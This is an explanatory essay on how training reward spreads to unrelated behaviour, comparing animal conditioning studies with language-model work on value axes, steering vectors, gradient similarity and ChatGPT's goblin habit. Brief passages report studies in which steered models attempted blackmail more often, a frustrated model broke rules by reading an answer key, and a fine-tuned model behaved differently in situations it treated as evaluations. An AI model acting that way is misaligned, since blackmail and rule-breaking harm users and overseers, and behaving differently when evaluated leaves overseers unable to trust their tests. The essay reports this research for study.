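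Pigeons eat by pecking, so expecting food may have been enough to make them peck, without any accidental reward. But other researchers saw very little pecking under similar conditions. Timberlake and Lucas (1985) ran eight experiments to investigate this difference and concluded that the rituals probably develop from the birds' natural ways of looking for food. Skinner remained unpersuaded. In a passage from *Upon Further Reflection* quoted by the B. F. Skinner Foundation, he says he repeated the demonstration many times and the form of the ritual was unpredictable. Accidental reward would explain unpredictable rituals better than natural feeding behavior would.

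Edward Thorndike reported a related effect in people in 1933. Participants guessed a number for each word in a long list, and an experimenter called each guess right or wrong. On the next run through the list, people tended to repeat the guesses called right. They also repeated wrong guesses more often if they were close to a right one in the list. Thorndike called this the spread of effect and took it to mean that reward strengthens neighboring responses too.

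Later researchers found a simpler explanation for at least part of this effect. People tend to guess numbers in habitual sequences, so someone who repeats a rewarded 4 may also repeat the 7 that came after it, even if the reward didn't strengthen the 7. In 1949, Fred Sheffield showed that such habits could produce a similar pattern without any reward or learning. Neither the pigeon experiments nor the guessing experiments therefore provide secure evidence that reward strengthens unrelated responses merely because they occur close to it.

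### Similar cues and new places

A cue that does gain strength can affect responses to similar cues. In 1956, Norman Guttman and Harry Kalish trained pigeons to peck a key lit with one color, then tested them with other colors without giving food. The birds pecked most at the original color and less and less at colors further from it in wavelength. Psychologists call this pattern a generalization gradient.

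It is harder to predict what happens when an identical cue appears in very different surroundings. The Rescorla-Wagner rule assumes that the cue keeps all of its strength. John Pearce instead proposed that animals learn about the whole pattern of cues present, and that this learning carries over to another pattern according to their similarity. In a version from 1994, the similarity of two patterns is

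$$S = \frac{n_C^2}{n_1 n_2},$$

where $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of features in the two patterns and $n_C$ is the number they share. Suppose that an arithmetic page and a travel page have ten features each and share only a triangle in the margin. Their similarity is then 1/100, so almost nothing that an animal learned about the first page would carry over to the second. If they shared five features, it would be 25/100.

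Changing the surroundings can also bring back a response that seemed to have disappeared. If a cue repeatedly appears without the expected outcome, the response to it fades, a process psychologists call extinction. The Rescorla-Wagner rule treats extinction as unlearning. With $\lambda$ at zero, ten trials without food would reduce a strength of 0.97 to about 0.03.

Mark Bouton and Robert Bolles showed in 1979 that a learned fear can return after extinction. Rats learned to fear a cue in one box and lost that fear in another, but it returned when the researchers put them back in the first box. Later experiments showed that extinguished responses can also return in a third, unfamiliar place, and that lever pressing for food can return after a change of place too. Bouton concluded that extinction adds new learning tied to the place where it happens and leaves much of the original learning intact.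 Testing a cue only where extinction occurred could therefore miss an influence it still has elsewhere.

### When an incidental cue does gain value

A cue is most likely to gain value if it is present before the animal has learned a better predictor. Kamin found that blocking was only partial if the rats had not fully learned about the noise before he added the light.

A cue can also gain strength later if the outcome changes when the cue appears. In another of Kamin's experiments, rats first learned that the noise predicted a mild shock. When the light was added to the noise, the shock became four times as strong. The rats then learned to fear the light, with a median ratio of 0.14. The stronger shock alone does not explain this, because rats that received it throughout had a ratio of 0.36. In the earlier arithmetic example, doubling $\lambda$ to 2 when X appears would let X reach about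 0.51 instead of 0.014.

Noticeable cues also tend to gain more value than faint ones. When Kamin paired the light with a faint noise from the start, the ratio was 0.03 for the light and 0.42 for the noise. Psychologists call this effect overshadowing. With a much stronger shock, however, the rats learned to fear both cues.

Animals are slower to learn that a cue predicts something if they have already met it repeatedly with no consequence. Psychologists call this latent inhibition. Pearce and Bouton cite several experiments in which the effect depended on place, so a cue that is familiar in one setting may be easier to learn about in another.

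Theories differ on how readily animals learn about cues that predict reward only some of the time. Nicholas Mackintosh proposed in 1975 that animals attend most to the best available predictor, so they should learn little about an unreliable cue if a better one is present. Pearce and Geoffrey Hall proposed that animals attend most to cues whose consequences are uncertain, which would make them learn faster about an unreliable cue. Fixman and colleagues note that experiments support both views.

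## The view that reward acts on a general sense of good and bad

In animals, a cue tends to gain the most value when nothing else predicts the reward better. In *How's it going?* (which also appeared as *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis*), Han, Chalmers and Izmailov (2026) trained language models under a similar condition, in a maze where the emoji on a square determined whether moving there earned a reward or a penalty. They conclude that training made use of an internal estimate the models already had of how well or badly things were going relative to their goals. If reward generally acts on such an estimate, training on one task could make a model more confident or more compliant on unrelated tasks.

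Han and colleagues needed the emoji to be neutral because they wanted to see what reward does without the associations that most training tasks already have. For example, a model that learns to write insecure code may get worse in other ways simply because human writing links insecure code with carelessness or malice.

### A maze of neutral emoji

Each square of the maze held an emoji of a drafting ruler, a card index or a receipt. The model earned 20 points for moving onto a ruler, lost 10 for a card index and lost 0.1 for a receipt. Han and colleagues call these squares Gold, Mold and Path, but those names never appeared in the prompts. At each step, the prompt gave the model's coordinates and the emoji to its north, east, south and west, but not the whole maze. The model had to answer with a single letter for its next move. Squares turned into Mold after a visit, so the model could not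 retrace its steps.

The main model was Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small model with about four billion weights. Han and colleagues trained it with Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO that does not divide by the group's standard deviation.

The model earned points by moving onto the ruler, so its reward depended on these emoji. They therefore differ from an incidental cue, such as a triangle in the margin of an arithmetic problem, which earns nothing. The maze shows how a model comes to represent the things its reward depends on, but not whether it would represent an incidental cue in the same way.

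### Two vectors that point in nearly opposite directions

After training, Han and colleagues recorded the model's activations as it made the last move of each trip through the maze. They averaged these separately for trips that ended on Gold, Mold and Path. The reward vector is the Gold average minus the mean of the other two:

$$v_{\text{Gold}} = \bar a_{\text{Gold}} - \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\bar a_{\text{Mold}} + \bar a_{\text{Path}}\big).$$

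The punishment vector, $v_{\text{Mold}}$, has the same form with Gold and Mold swapped. For comparison, the researchers also computed both vectors in the model before maze training.

In *functional-wellbeing*, a replication that uses the original code, David Africa reports that the cosine of the angle between the reward and punishment vectors was about −0.85. A cosine of 0 would mean the vectors were at right angles, and −1 would mean they pointed in opposite directions, so the two are close to being opposite ends of one axis.

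Part of this opposition comes from the arithmetic, because each vector subtracts some of the other's average. If the three averages were equally far apart, the cosine would be −0.5 even if the model represented Gold and Mold as different but not opposite. Han and colleagues also tried subtracting only the Path average. Equally spaced averages would then give a cosine of +0.5, but the two vectors still pointed in roughly opposite directions, so the arithmetic alone does not explain the result.

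Africa's replication gives the cosine at several points:

| Model | Training steps | Cosine, averaged over late layers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 400 | −0.54 |
| Qwen3-14B | 100 | +0.15 |
| Qwen3-14B | 375 | −0.86 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 400 | +0.09 |

Africa uses only late layers because the cosine is strongly negative in every model's early layers, where it reflects only that Gold and Mold are different emoji. The larger Qwen model gives the most convincing result because its cosine went from slightly positive to strongly negative as training continued. The smaller Qwen model's cosine of −0.54 is weaker evidence than it looks because equally spaced averages would give a similar value.

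The Llama model did not master the maze. Africa suggests that models start using the axis only if they learn the task. That fits the table, but a single failed run can't separate the effect of learning from other differences between Llama and Qwen. Han and colleagues report that their results held across model families.

Their most important control swapped the emoji, so that the card index earned the reward and the ruler brought the penalty. The effects still followed the reward, whereas they should have reversed if the vectors had merely recorded the difference between rulers and card indexes. The effects also held across model sizes, with a different reinforcement learning algorithm, and whether training changed all of a model's weights or only a small set of added ones.

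*Desiderata for functional welfare experiments on LLMs* still calls the maze only "(mostly)" neutral. The emoji swap rules out effects from prior associations with particular emoji, but a model trained on a lot of text about mazes may already associate them with success and failure.

### How the vectors change behavior

The punishment vector makes words for failure and impossibility more likely, and it aligns with negative emotion concepts. To see what else it does, Han and colleagues steered models with it on tasks unrelated to the maze.

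Adding the punishment vector made the model's answers about its own state and about the maze emoji more negative, as judged by another language model. On school mathematics problems, the model began to interrupt sound reasoning with loops of self-doubt ("Wait — no, that's not right"). It also became less confident in its answers to factual questions, which the researchers measured by asking it whether an answer was correct and comparing the probabilities of "True" and "False". Finally, it refused more requests, including harmless ones. Adding the reward vector had the opposite effects.

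This combination suggests a general cause, though not necessarily a sense of good and bad. A direction that favored agreement might produce much of the same pattern, because calling an answer true, complying with a request and speaking cheerfully are all a little like saying yes. Such a direction would be less likely to cause the loops of self-doubt.

Even without steering, the reward vector was more active after correct answers than after incorrect ones. This was true for both mathematics and general knowledge questions, even when the researchers compared answers of similar confidence. However, Williams points out that in the mathematics test the model had just read "That's right" or "That's wrong". The activations might therefore reflect that feedback rather than the model's own estimate of how it was doing.

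### An axis that existed before the maze

The same vectors affected models that had not been trained in the maze. Adding a direction to a model's activations can have a specific effect only if the model's later layers already respond to that direction. So if the punishment vector lowered these models' confidence in their arithmetic, the link between that direction and doubt must have existed before maze training. Han and colleagues found the effects even in models trained only to predict text, which suggests that training a model to be an assistant doesn't create the link either.

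Maze training did change how the model represented the ends of its trips. The Gold and Mold vectors lined up with positive and negative emotions only after training. Han and colleagues say that reinforcement learning "recruits" the axis because the axis already existed and training attached the maze's outcomes to it.

*Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) reviews other recent evidence that value-like directions form early. Tagliabue and colleagues found a "pain" direction in 25 models, including some that had only learned to predict text. Berg and Kaiser found that directions for valence hardly changed between successive training stages of the model OLMo.

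The effects also largely persisted when Han and colleagues replaced reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, which uses no rewards. This counts against the idea that reward itself has a special connection to the axis. The policy gradient makes this result less surprising, because when the advantage is 1, the update for a response is the same as in supervised fine-tuning on that response. Both methods teach the model to head for Gold and stay away from Mold, and the axis may reflect having that goal, regardless of how the model learned it. If so, a developer could not avoid the effect just by training on good examples instead of rewards.

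### Emotions and preferences

Researchers have also found directions that resemble the maze axis without using a maze. For example, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic found emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that differ mainly along one dimension, with emotions such as joy toward one end and fear toward the other. Williams reports that an emotion's position on this dimension correlated at 0.81 with people's ratings of its valence. Activations also shifted along the dimension when the researchers changed only the number in a prompt that gave a user's Tylenol dose, raising it from a safe amount to a dangerous one.

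In Han and colleagues' comparison, the reward vector fell on the positive side of this emotion dimension and the punishment vector on the negative side, but the cosine between the dimension and the maze axis was only 0.12. This overlap is probably not a coincidence, because Qwen3-4B's activations have about 2,500 dimensions, and two random directions in such a space usually have a cosine within about 0.04 of zero. Still, the emotion dimension accounts for only about 1.4% (0.12²) of the maze axis's squared length. If reward acted on a single sense of good and bad, the match should have been much closer.

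The emotion vectors can strongly affect behavior. According to Jhaveri and colleagues, steering Claude toward desperation raised its rate of attempted blackmail in a test scenario from 22% to 72%. But Williams notes that steering toward either happiness or sadness reduced blackmail, so the pleasantness of an emotion does not explain the effect. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) makes the broader criticism that the vectors change what the model writes but, unlike emotions in an animal, do not reorganize its attention, decision speed and motivation.

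Preference vectors are closer to the animal experiments because they affect choices. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma-3-27B pairs of tasks from a pool of 6,000 and recorded which task in each pair it chose to complete. They gave every task a score that best accounted for these choices, then fitted a weighted sum of the model's activations to predict the scores. The weights form the preference vector. Its predictions correlated with the scores at 0.87 for new tasks and 0.83 for tasks from a topic left out of the fitting.

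The researchers then added the vector to the activations for one task in a pair and subtracted it from those for the other. The model chose a task about 1% of the time under the strongest push against it and about 99% of the time under the strongest push in its favor. A random direction of the same size had no effect. The vector's predictions also changed when the model's preferences did. Adding "you adore cheese" to the prompt raised the predicted scores of tasks about cheese, and the predictions correlated closely with the resulting changes in choice (r = 0.95).

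This is strong evidence that a direction in a model's activations can act as a scale of value when the activations are pushed along it. It is weaker evidence that the model relies on that scale, since deleting the direction barely changed the model's ordinary choices. The experiment also involved no new training, so it can't show whether reward changes where a task or cue falls on the scale. The readings also depend on the character the model is playing. Harmful tasks scored lower than harmless ones when Gemma played its usual assistant, but higher when a prompt told it to play an evil character.

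### A value axis found in conversation

Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026), in *The Value Axis*, used feedback in the text to find a direction much like the maze axis. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 300 conversations in which a player rewrites paragraphs to meet a hidden requirement, such as including a dash, and receives +1 or −1 after each attempt. They took the first paragraph written after the player worked out the requirement and fed it to another model, Qwen3-8B. They averaged the activations over the words after the dash and subtracted the average over the words before it. The difference is meant to capture what changes when the player meets the goal.

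The direction distinguished words before and after success very well for 25 requirements the researchers had not used to find it. Position may explain part of this, because words after a dash always come later in the paragraph than words before it. Tests on other tasks are more informative. The direction was more active for correct code than for code with errors, and its activity dropped just before the model backtracked on a hard mathematics problem. Steering toward high value made the model less likely to backtrack, and steering toward low value made it more likely.

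Jiang and colleagues also tested whether their direction merely made the model more likely to agree. Steering toward high value made the model say "yes" more often when asked if its answer would be correct, but less often when asked if it would be incorrect. The direction therefore seems to represent something like the model's confidence that it will succeed. Its resemblance to the maze axis makes it more likely that Han and colleagues found a similar kind of estimate.

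### Success, belief or role-play

Williams accepts that these directions are real and affect behavior, but argues that they may track something other than valence, such as success. The two can differ, since a cool-headed chess player can know who is winning without feeling good or bad about it, and people often become anxious just as they get close to what they want. Han and colleagues themselves describe the axis as an estimate of how well things are going relative to a goal, so Williams's argument limits how to interpret their result more than it disagrees with them.

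The directions might also represent beliefs about how someone feels. Sofroniew and colleagues found that Claude used the same emotion vectors for itself, for the user and for characters in stories. A person can know that a friend is sad without being sad, and a representation that works equally well for everyone in a conversation looks more like that kind of knowledge than like a feeling. Claude's usual expressions of sadness might also be a performance, since the vectors that were active when it responded sadly to a user were also active when a user asked it to play a sad character.

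Williams finds little evidence that the directions motivate a model to seek more of something or get away from it. The closest test comes from Ren and colleagues, who gave models a way to end a conversation. Models tended to leave more often in the kinds of conversation they ranked as making them less happy. But the models may have learned that some topics are inappropriate, which could explain both the rankings and the exits. The researchers also did not steer the models to see whether an internal state caused them to leave.

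Han and colleagues compare their maze axis to a "common currency", a neuroscience term for a single scale on which the brain compares unlike things, such as food and rest. Gilg and colleagues' vector fits this description to some extent, because it assigns values to separate options and can determine the choice between them. The maze axis fits it less well, because its vectors come from the ends of trips and there is no evidence that the model gives each possible move its own value and then compares them. At most, the self-doubt that steering caused suggests a scale for deciding whether to persist or try something else.

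These alternatives predict different kinds of spillover. An estimate of success should rise with any evidence that the model is succeeding and fall with any evidence that it is failing. If a cue has acquired value, the model should favor it even where it has no bearing on success. There is no clear sign so far that the maze-trained models learned to favor the rewarded emoji outside the maze. Williams proposes several experiments that could help distinguish valence from closely related concepts.

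### Does ordinary training move a model along the axis?

That steering along an axis changes behavior does not mean that training moves the model along it. To cause spillover, training would have to leave the model at a different point on the axis during unrelated tasks, when nobody is steering. For a prompt $x$, that displacement is

$$\Delta(x) = \hat v \cdot \big(h_{\text{after}}(x) - h_{\text{before}}(x)\big),$$

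where $h_{\text{before}}$ and $h_{\text{after}}$ are the activations before and after training, and $\hat v$ is the axis scaled to a length of one. A general change of state would shift $\Delta$ in the same direction on most unrelated prompts. A cue that had gained value would shift it only, or mainly, when the cue was present.

Han and colleagues have shown that steering changes behavior and that training links the maze's outcomes to the axis, but not that maze training shifts a model along that axis on other tasks. Jhaveri and colleagues sort studies by whether the effects occurred naturally or required editing a model's activations or weights, and they list the maze study's effects on confidence, backtracking and refusal as effects of steering.

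A direction can evidently have large effects at strengths that a model rarely reaches by itself. In the work on the "pain" direction, steering raised the share of harmful choices from 0–4% to 25–75%. Some conversations also made the direction more active without steering, but the model never chose the harmful option in those cases.

Changes in a model's state sometimes affect its behavior even without steering. When Jhaveri and colleagues repeatedly rejected Gemma 3 27B's answers, the model expressed more frustration and became more likely to break rules. The rate at which it read an answer key rose by 38 percentage points. Fine-tuning the model on its own narrated solutions reduced both the frustration and the rule-breaking, even when the original and fine-tuned models received identical conversations. So training can change how a model responds to failure, but the researchers intended this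 change, whereas spillover would be a side effect of training for some other purpose.

Jiang and colleagues provide the best evidence on training done for another purpose. After they fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on either school mathematics problems or science questions, their value axis became more active on new questions of the same kind, but not on a different set of mathematics problems. The change was therefore limited to the trained domain, since a general change of state should also have appeared on the other problems.

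Their experiments with words come closer to a conditioned cue. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model, to make each of 50 models pick one particular word from short lists. That word activated the value axis more than the other options 21% of the time before training, about the rate expected by chance, and 36.2% of the time afterward. Training also increased how much the word activated the axis in ordinary sentences, and this increase was about 25 times as large as for words that training had not favored.

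The researchers then gave 20 of these models 225 coding problems and asked them to use the preferred word when naming things in their code. The models wrote fewer lines and fewer explanatory comments, as they did when steered toward high value. Other words didn't have this effect, and models that had learned to avoid a word wrote more when they had to use it. A preference for a word such as "grapefruit" had spilled over into how a model explained its code.

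This experiment differs from the case of the triangle because the models had to write the word themselves, and training had reinforced choosing that word. When the word appeared in the user's message, Jiang and colleagues did not find the same increase along the axis. Steering up the value of an option in the user's message also did not make the models pick it more often. They conclude that the axis reflects the model's confidence in what it is doing, not how desirable the word is in itself. A triangle in the margin would be part of the prompt, where they did not find the effect.

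In another test, a name in the prompt did raise activity on the value axis. Jiang and colleagues examined a model that other researchers had fine-tuned on invented documents about "Wood Labs", a fictional company that evaluates AI systems. The model had then learned to write code in a particular style in situations it treated as evaluations. The value axis was about 0.7 standard deviations more active when the prompt mentioned Wood Labs than it was for prompts about ordinary use. The original model showed almost no difference. But the name indicated which style of code to write, and clearer information about what would count as success could explain the higher reading.

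## The view that reward strengthens whatever accompanies it

Reinforcement learning can change unrelated behavior even if the model doesn't come to value anything new. The policy gradient makes whole high-scoring responses more likely, so it strengthens whatever they tend to contain, including a word that the developer never meant to reward. The same weights produce the model's answers to every other prompt, so the word can turn up there too. On this view, a model mentions goblins in a recipe only because training made the word more likely, not because it finds goblins good.

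The idea owes much to *Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022), which argues against treating reward as what a trained system wants. Turner writes that reward "chisels cognitive grooves" into the system. If a developer rewards a robot for picking up trash, the reward strengthens the robot's routines for recognizing trash, seeking it out and putting it away. The robot doesn't have to care about the reward itself. The argument also covers things the developer did not intend to reinforce. If the goal is the only red object in a training environment, rewarding a system for reaching the goal also rewards it for reaching red objects.

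Turner later added that a language model may already have learned to think about reward from text before reinforcement learning begins, and that training could strengthen those thoughts too. Reward should likewise strengthen a model's use of the estimate of success that Han and colleagues found, if that estimate helps the model produce high-scoring responses. The two accounts are therefore compatible, but this one can explain spillover without such an estimate.

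### When an incidental feature grows

Suppose a response contains some feature, such as the word "goblin", with probability $p$, and responses that contain it score $\delta$ higher on average than those that don't. Let $z = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$ be the log-odds of the feature, and suppose training can adjust $z$ directly.

The average advantage is $\delta(1-p)$ for responses with the feature and $-\delta p$ for the rest. Raising $z$ changes the log-probability of the feature at a rate of $1-p$ and the log-probability of its absence at a rate of $-p$. Multiplying these together, and weighting each case by how often it occurs, gives the expected change per step at learning rate $\eta$:

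$$\frac{dz}{dt} = \eta\big[\,p\cdot\delta(1-p)\cdot(1-p) + (1-p)\cdot(-\delta p)\cdot(-p)\,\big] = \eta\,\delta\,p(1-p).$$

Growth is slow when the feature is rare, because the model seldom produces anything for the reward to strengthen. It is fastest in log-odds when half the responses have the feature. The time needed to go from $z_0$ to $z_1$ is

$$T = \frac{1}{\eta\delta}\Big[\,2z + e^{z} - e^{-z}\Big]_{z_0}^{z_1}.$$

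With $\delta = 0.2$ and a learning rate of 1, this gives:

| Share of responses with the feature | Steps needed |
|---|---|
| 0.1% to 1% | about 4,520 |
| 1% to 10% | about 474 |
| 10% to 50% | about 66 |

The learning rate is arbitrary here, so only the ratios mean much. Going from 1% to 10% takes about seven times as long as going from 10% to 50%. A habit could therefore seem harmless for most of a training run and then spread quickly.

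If $\delta$ is zero, the expected change is zero and only sampling noise remains. In the earlier group of four answers to 17 × 6, a needless "Certainly" received an advantage of 1.5 because it happened to begin the only correct answer. In another group it might begin a wrong answer and become less likely. These accidental rewards tend to cancel. Skinner, by contrast, thought accidental rewards could build up a pigeon's ritual. Noise can still move a feature a long way in one run, but the direction is due to chance and may differ in a second run.

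The feature doesn't have to affect the score for $\delta$ to be positive. Suppose a model is more likely to write "Certainly" in attempts where it has found the right method. Responses with the word will then score higher on average, even if the scoring program checks only the final number. Once nearly all responses are correct, those with the word score about the same as those without it, and $\delta$ shrinks toward zero. This resembles the animal experiments, in which an incidental cue gained most if it was present before the animal had learned a better predictor.

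GRPO can turn a tiny difference in reward into a large advantage, because it divides each score's difference from the group mean by the group's standard deviation. If four answers to a prompt are equally good, but one mentions a goblin and scores 0.81 while the others score 0.80, the advantages are almost exactly 1.5 for the goblin answer and −0.5 for the others, the same as if the scores had been 1 and 0. When the answers also differ in quality, those differences increase the standard deviation, so mentioning a goblin has less effect on the advantages.

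This derivation applies to features of the response, which the model can produce more or less often. The model doesn't produce a triangle in the margin of the prompt, so training can't make the triangle more likely to appear. The account therefore more easily explains how a rewarded habit could spread than how a triangle could start to influence travel advice.

### How a reward on one prompt affects another

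Training on one response changes the probability of another to the extent that both depend on the weights in the same way. Let $g(x, y)$ be the gradient term in the policy gradient, the direction to move the weights to make response $y$ to prompt $x$ more likely. If the model gives that response and receives advantage $A$, the log-probability of some other response $y'$ to another prompt $x'$ changes by approximately

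$$\Delta \log \pi_\theta(y' \mid x') \;\approx\; \eta\,A\; g(x', y')\cdot g(x, y).$$

The dot means multiplying the two gradients number by number and adding the results. The total is large and positive if the same changes to the weights would make both responses more likely. If it is zero, training on the first response doesn't change the probability of the second, at least for a small step.

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, use a more detailed version of this formula. They first illustrate it with a network that classifies handwritten digits. Training the network to label an image as a 4 also makes it more likely to label similar-looking 9s as 4s, but hardly changes how it labels images that look quite different.

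Ren and Sutherland then fine-tuned several small language models on 5,000 questions with preferred answers. During training, the answer to one training question became steadily more likely as an answer to a different one. Preferred answers the models had never trained on also became more likely at first, then less likely. Answers with their words in random order became less likely throughout. They suggest that the first result could explain why some fine-tuned models answer one question with facts or phrases that belong to another.

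This was supervised fine-tuning, but *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (Ren, 2025) extends the analysis to GRPO. Ren and Sutherland also found that, by their measure, ChatGPT's responses were all very similar, regardless of topic. Similarity in this sense can evidently depend on style as well as subject, which may help verbal habits spread widely.

Tomihari (2026) shows in *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* that reinforcement learning can make a model generally more confident because its internal representations of different texts are so similar. Greater confidence after training is therefore poor evidence, by itself, that reward has acted on a sense of good and bad.

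What happens on the other prompts matters too. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, write the change in a response's log-probability as an average over all $N$ training prompts:

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x'} \operatorname{Cov}_{y'}\big[\,r(x',y'),\ K\big((x,y),(x',y')\big)\big].$$

Here $r$ is the reward and $K$ is the gradient similarity from the previous formula. The response becomes more likely if similar responses tend to score well across the training prompts. The rule $\delta p(1-p)$ is a simple case, because it is the covariance between the reward and the presence of the feature.

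Li and colleagues tested this with a very small model, of about 100,000 weights, that learned 64 multiplication problems. The scoring program rewarded the correct answer and one wrong answer to each problem. The rewarded wrong answer was different for every problem in some runs and the same for all 64 in others. Before reinforcement learning with GRPO, about 13% of the rewarded answers were wrong. Training lowered this share by about 10 percentage points when the wrong answers were different, but raised it by about 66 points when they were the same.

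If only one problem accepts a wrong answer, that answer gets a negative advantage whenever the model tries it on the others, which makes it less likely on every problem. A wrong answer that all the problems accept gets no such penalty. When the researchers gave each problem its own copy of the model, with no shared weights, the number of problems that accepted the same wrong answer made almost no difference. The learning rate sometimes determined whether a wrong answer became more or less common overall. But at every learning rate at which training was stable, widely accepted wrong answers ended up more common than those accepted by only one problem.

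If this carries over to large models, a habit rewarded in one setting should spread furthest when it doesn't affect the score in other settings. For example, training would discourage a model from mentioning goblins in ordinary conversation if the reward model gave those mentions a lower score, but not if they had no effect on the score.

In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026), the rewarded text had no visible connection to the behavior that changed. Small language models wrote lists of invented words or numbers, and a judge model scored them. The researchers had given the judge a favorite animal, for example by telling it that it loved elephants. The rules excluded the animals' names from the lists. After 80 steps of GRPO, the researchers compared each trained model's preference between two animals with that of a model whose judge had preferred the other animal.

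Of 46 usable combinations of model, judge, type of list and pair of animals, 17 showed a reliable shift toward the judge's favorite. When Kim and Choi removed only the part of the reward that differed between the two judges, the shift disappeared. The shifts were small. A typical one changed the relative likelihood of the two animal names by about 7%, and in several combinations the models' actual choices of animal barely changed.

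The judges' scores seem to have reflected word associations more than likes and dislikes. Judges favored invented words that shared letters with their animal's name, and their preference for larger or smaller numbers depended on the animal. Most of the number preferences remained when a judge was told that it hated the animal. In one set of six comparisons, the trained model acquired the preference five times when the judge loved the animal, three times when it hated the animal, and twice when the prompt merely mentioned it. If only the judge's attitude mattered, the model should not have acquired the preference when the judge hated the animal or when the prompt merely mentioned it.

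A weakness of gradient similarity as an explanation is that any two behaviors that changed together can easily be called similar after the fact. Kim and Choi avoided this by measuring, before training, whether the lists a judge favored were also the ones that would move the model's animal preference. Most combinations in which the preference reached the model had clear alignment of this kind, but some well-aligned combinations showed no reliable shift.

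Similarity also doesn't explain why two responses depend on the same weights. Both may rely on the same internal estimate of success, as Han and colleagues' account would suggest. An experiment would count against that account if it showed behavior spreading between responses that are similar in wording or style but differ in whether the model appears to be succeeding.

### How goblins spread through ChatGPT

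The best-documented case in a commercial system is ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins, gremlins and similar creatures, usually as metaphors. OpenAI first saw the pattern clearly in November 2025, after it launched GPT-5.1. Users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so the company checked for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had come across a few goblins and gremlins asked to include those words in the check. ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch and its use of "gremlin" by 52%, though this did not seem especially alarming at the time.

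With GPT-5.4 there were many more creatures, and OpenAI noticed that they clustered among users who had chosen the "Nerdy" personality. The instructions for that personality asked the model to be a playful and "unapologetically nerdy" mentor. It produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. Relative to its share of responses, it therefore mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as the rest of ChatGPT:

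$$\frac{66.7/2.5}{33.3/97.5} \approx 78.$$

Playful instructions alone might produce some mentions of goblins, but these mentions also seemed to become more frequent from one model to the next. OpenAI therefore used Codex, its coding tool, to compare responses written during reinforcement learning that mentioned goblins or gremlins with responses to the same task that did not. The reward signal designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. It gave higher scores to the responses with creatures in 76.2% of the datasets examined, which means that $\delta$ was positive in those datasets.

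This view could explain the goblins in Nerdy responses, but OpenAI had applied the reward only when the Nerdy instructions were in place. It therefore tracked how often the model mentioned goblins during training, with and without those instructions. Mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in both conditions.

We would expect this if training had shifted something that both settings share. When a feature is rare, adding a fixed amount to its log-odds multiplies its probability by roughly the same factor, whatever its starting probability. For example, a shift that raised mentions from 1% to 2% of Nerdy responses would raise them from 0.01% to about 0.02% of other responses. If the learning had been specific to the Nerdy instructions, mentions would have risen by a much larger proportion in Nerdy responses than in others.

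OpenAI also describes a feedback loop. Reward makes a playful style more common, and some of the rewarded responses contain the tic. The model then produces the tic more often, and some of its responses are used for supervised fine-tuning, which makes the tic even more likely. When the company searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, it found many examples that mentioned goblins and gremlins. It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

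Recycling of this kind can make a side effect outlast the reward that caused it. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) makes the general point that training on selected outputs can fix a behavior in a model's weights. Recycling could also speed up the side effect's later growth. In the worked example, a feature takes about 474 steps to go from 1% to 10%, so fine-tuning that raised it to 10% would eliminate most of the steps needed to reach 50%.

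OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026. For later training, it removed the reward signal that favored creatures and filtered out examples with creature words. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, which had started training before the company found the cause. Employees who tested that model in Codex noticed the goblins at once, so OpenAI added an instruction to suppress them. The instruction, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, was never to talk about goblins, pigeons or other animals unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant".

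### What OpenAI's investigation leaves open

The evidence fits the view that reward strengthened an incidental habit. But OpenAI does not report training the same model without the Nerdy reward, so we can't tell how many of the goblin mentions the reward caused. OpenAI says only that the evidence "suggests" transfer from Nerdy training.

The 76.2% figure measures how consistently the reward favored creatures, not by how much. OpenAI also gives no comparable figure for other whimsical words. A reward for playful writing might favor dragons or wizards just as consistently, and then we would need another explanation for why goblins spread. Responses with goblins may also have been more playful in other ways, in which case the reward favored their general style and not the word.

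Fine-tuning on recycled responses or a change in the model's general character could also explain why goblins appeared more often in both conditions, and by nearly the same amount. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) includes laboratory versions of goblin training under different instructions, which are relevant to the second explanation.

Mentions of the creatures fell in mid-March, but this doesn't show that removing the reward worked. OpenAI attributes the fall to the end of the Nerdy personality, which had produced two-thirds of the goblin mentions. If those users had moved to ChatGPT's other settings, mentions would have fallen by about 66% with no change to the model's weights. GPT-5.5 is more informative because it never had a Nerdy setting, yet it mentioned the creatures more than GPT-5.4 did. By then the habit clearly did not depend on the Nerdy instructions, but either reward or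 recycled data could have sustained it.

### Words that human raters prefer

Chatbots also overuse more ordinary words, such as "delve" and "intricate". Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, investigated whether human feedback is responsible. They gave two versions of Meta's Llama 3.2 the first halves of 9,853 medical abstracts from 2020 and had them write the rest. Meta had trained one version only to predict text, and had given the other instruction training and DPO on human preferences as well.

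The second version used "nuanced" 51.4 times per million words, compared with 0.6 for the first. It used "underscore" as a verb 124.9 times per million, up from 4.3. It used 814 words significantly more often than the first version did, and 813 of these more often than the original human-written abstracts did.

The largest percentage increases are unreliable because they start from very small counts. At 0.6 per million, the first version would have written "nuanced" only once or twice in its 2.3 million words. "Radar" also appears high on the list, apparently because a few of the abstracts were about radar. Meta also changed more than the human feedback between the two versions, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the feedback.

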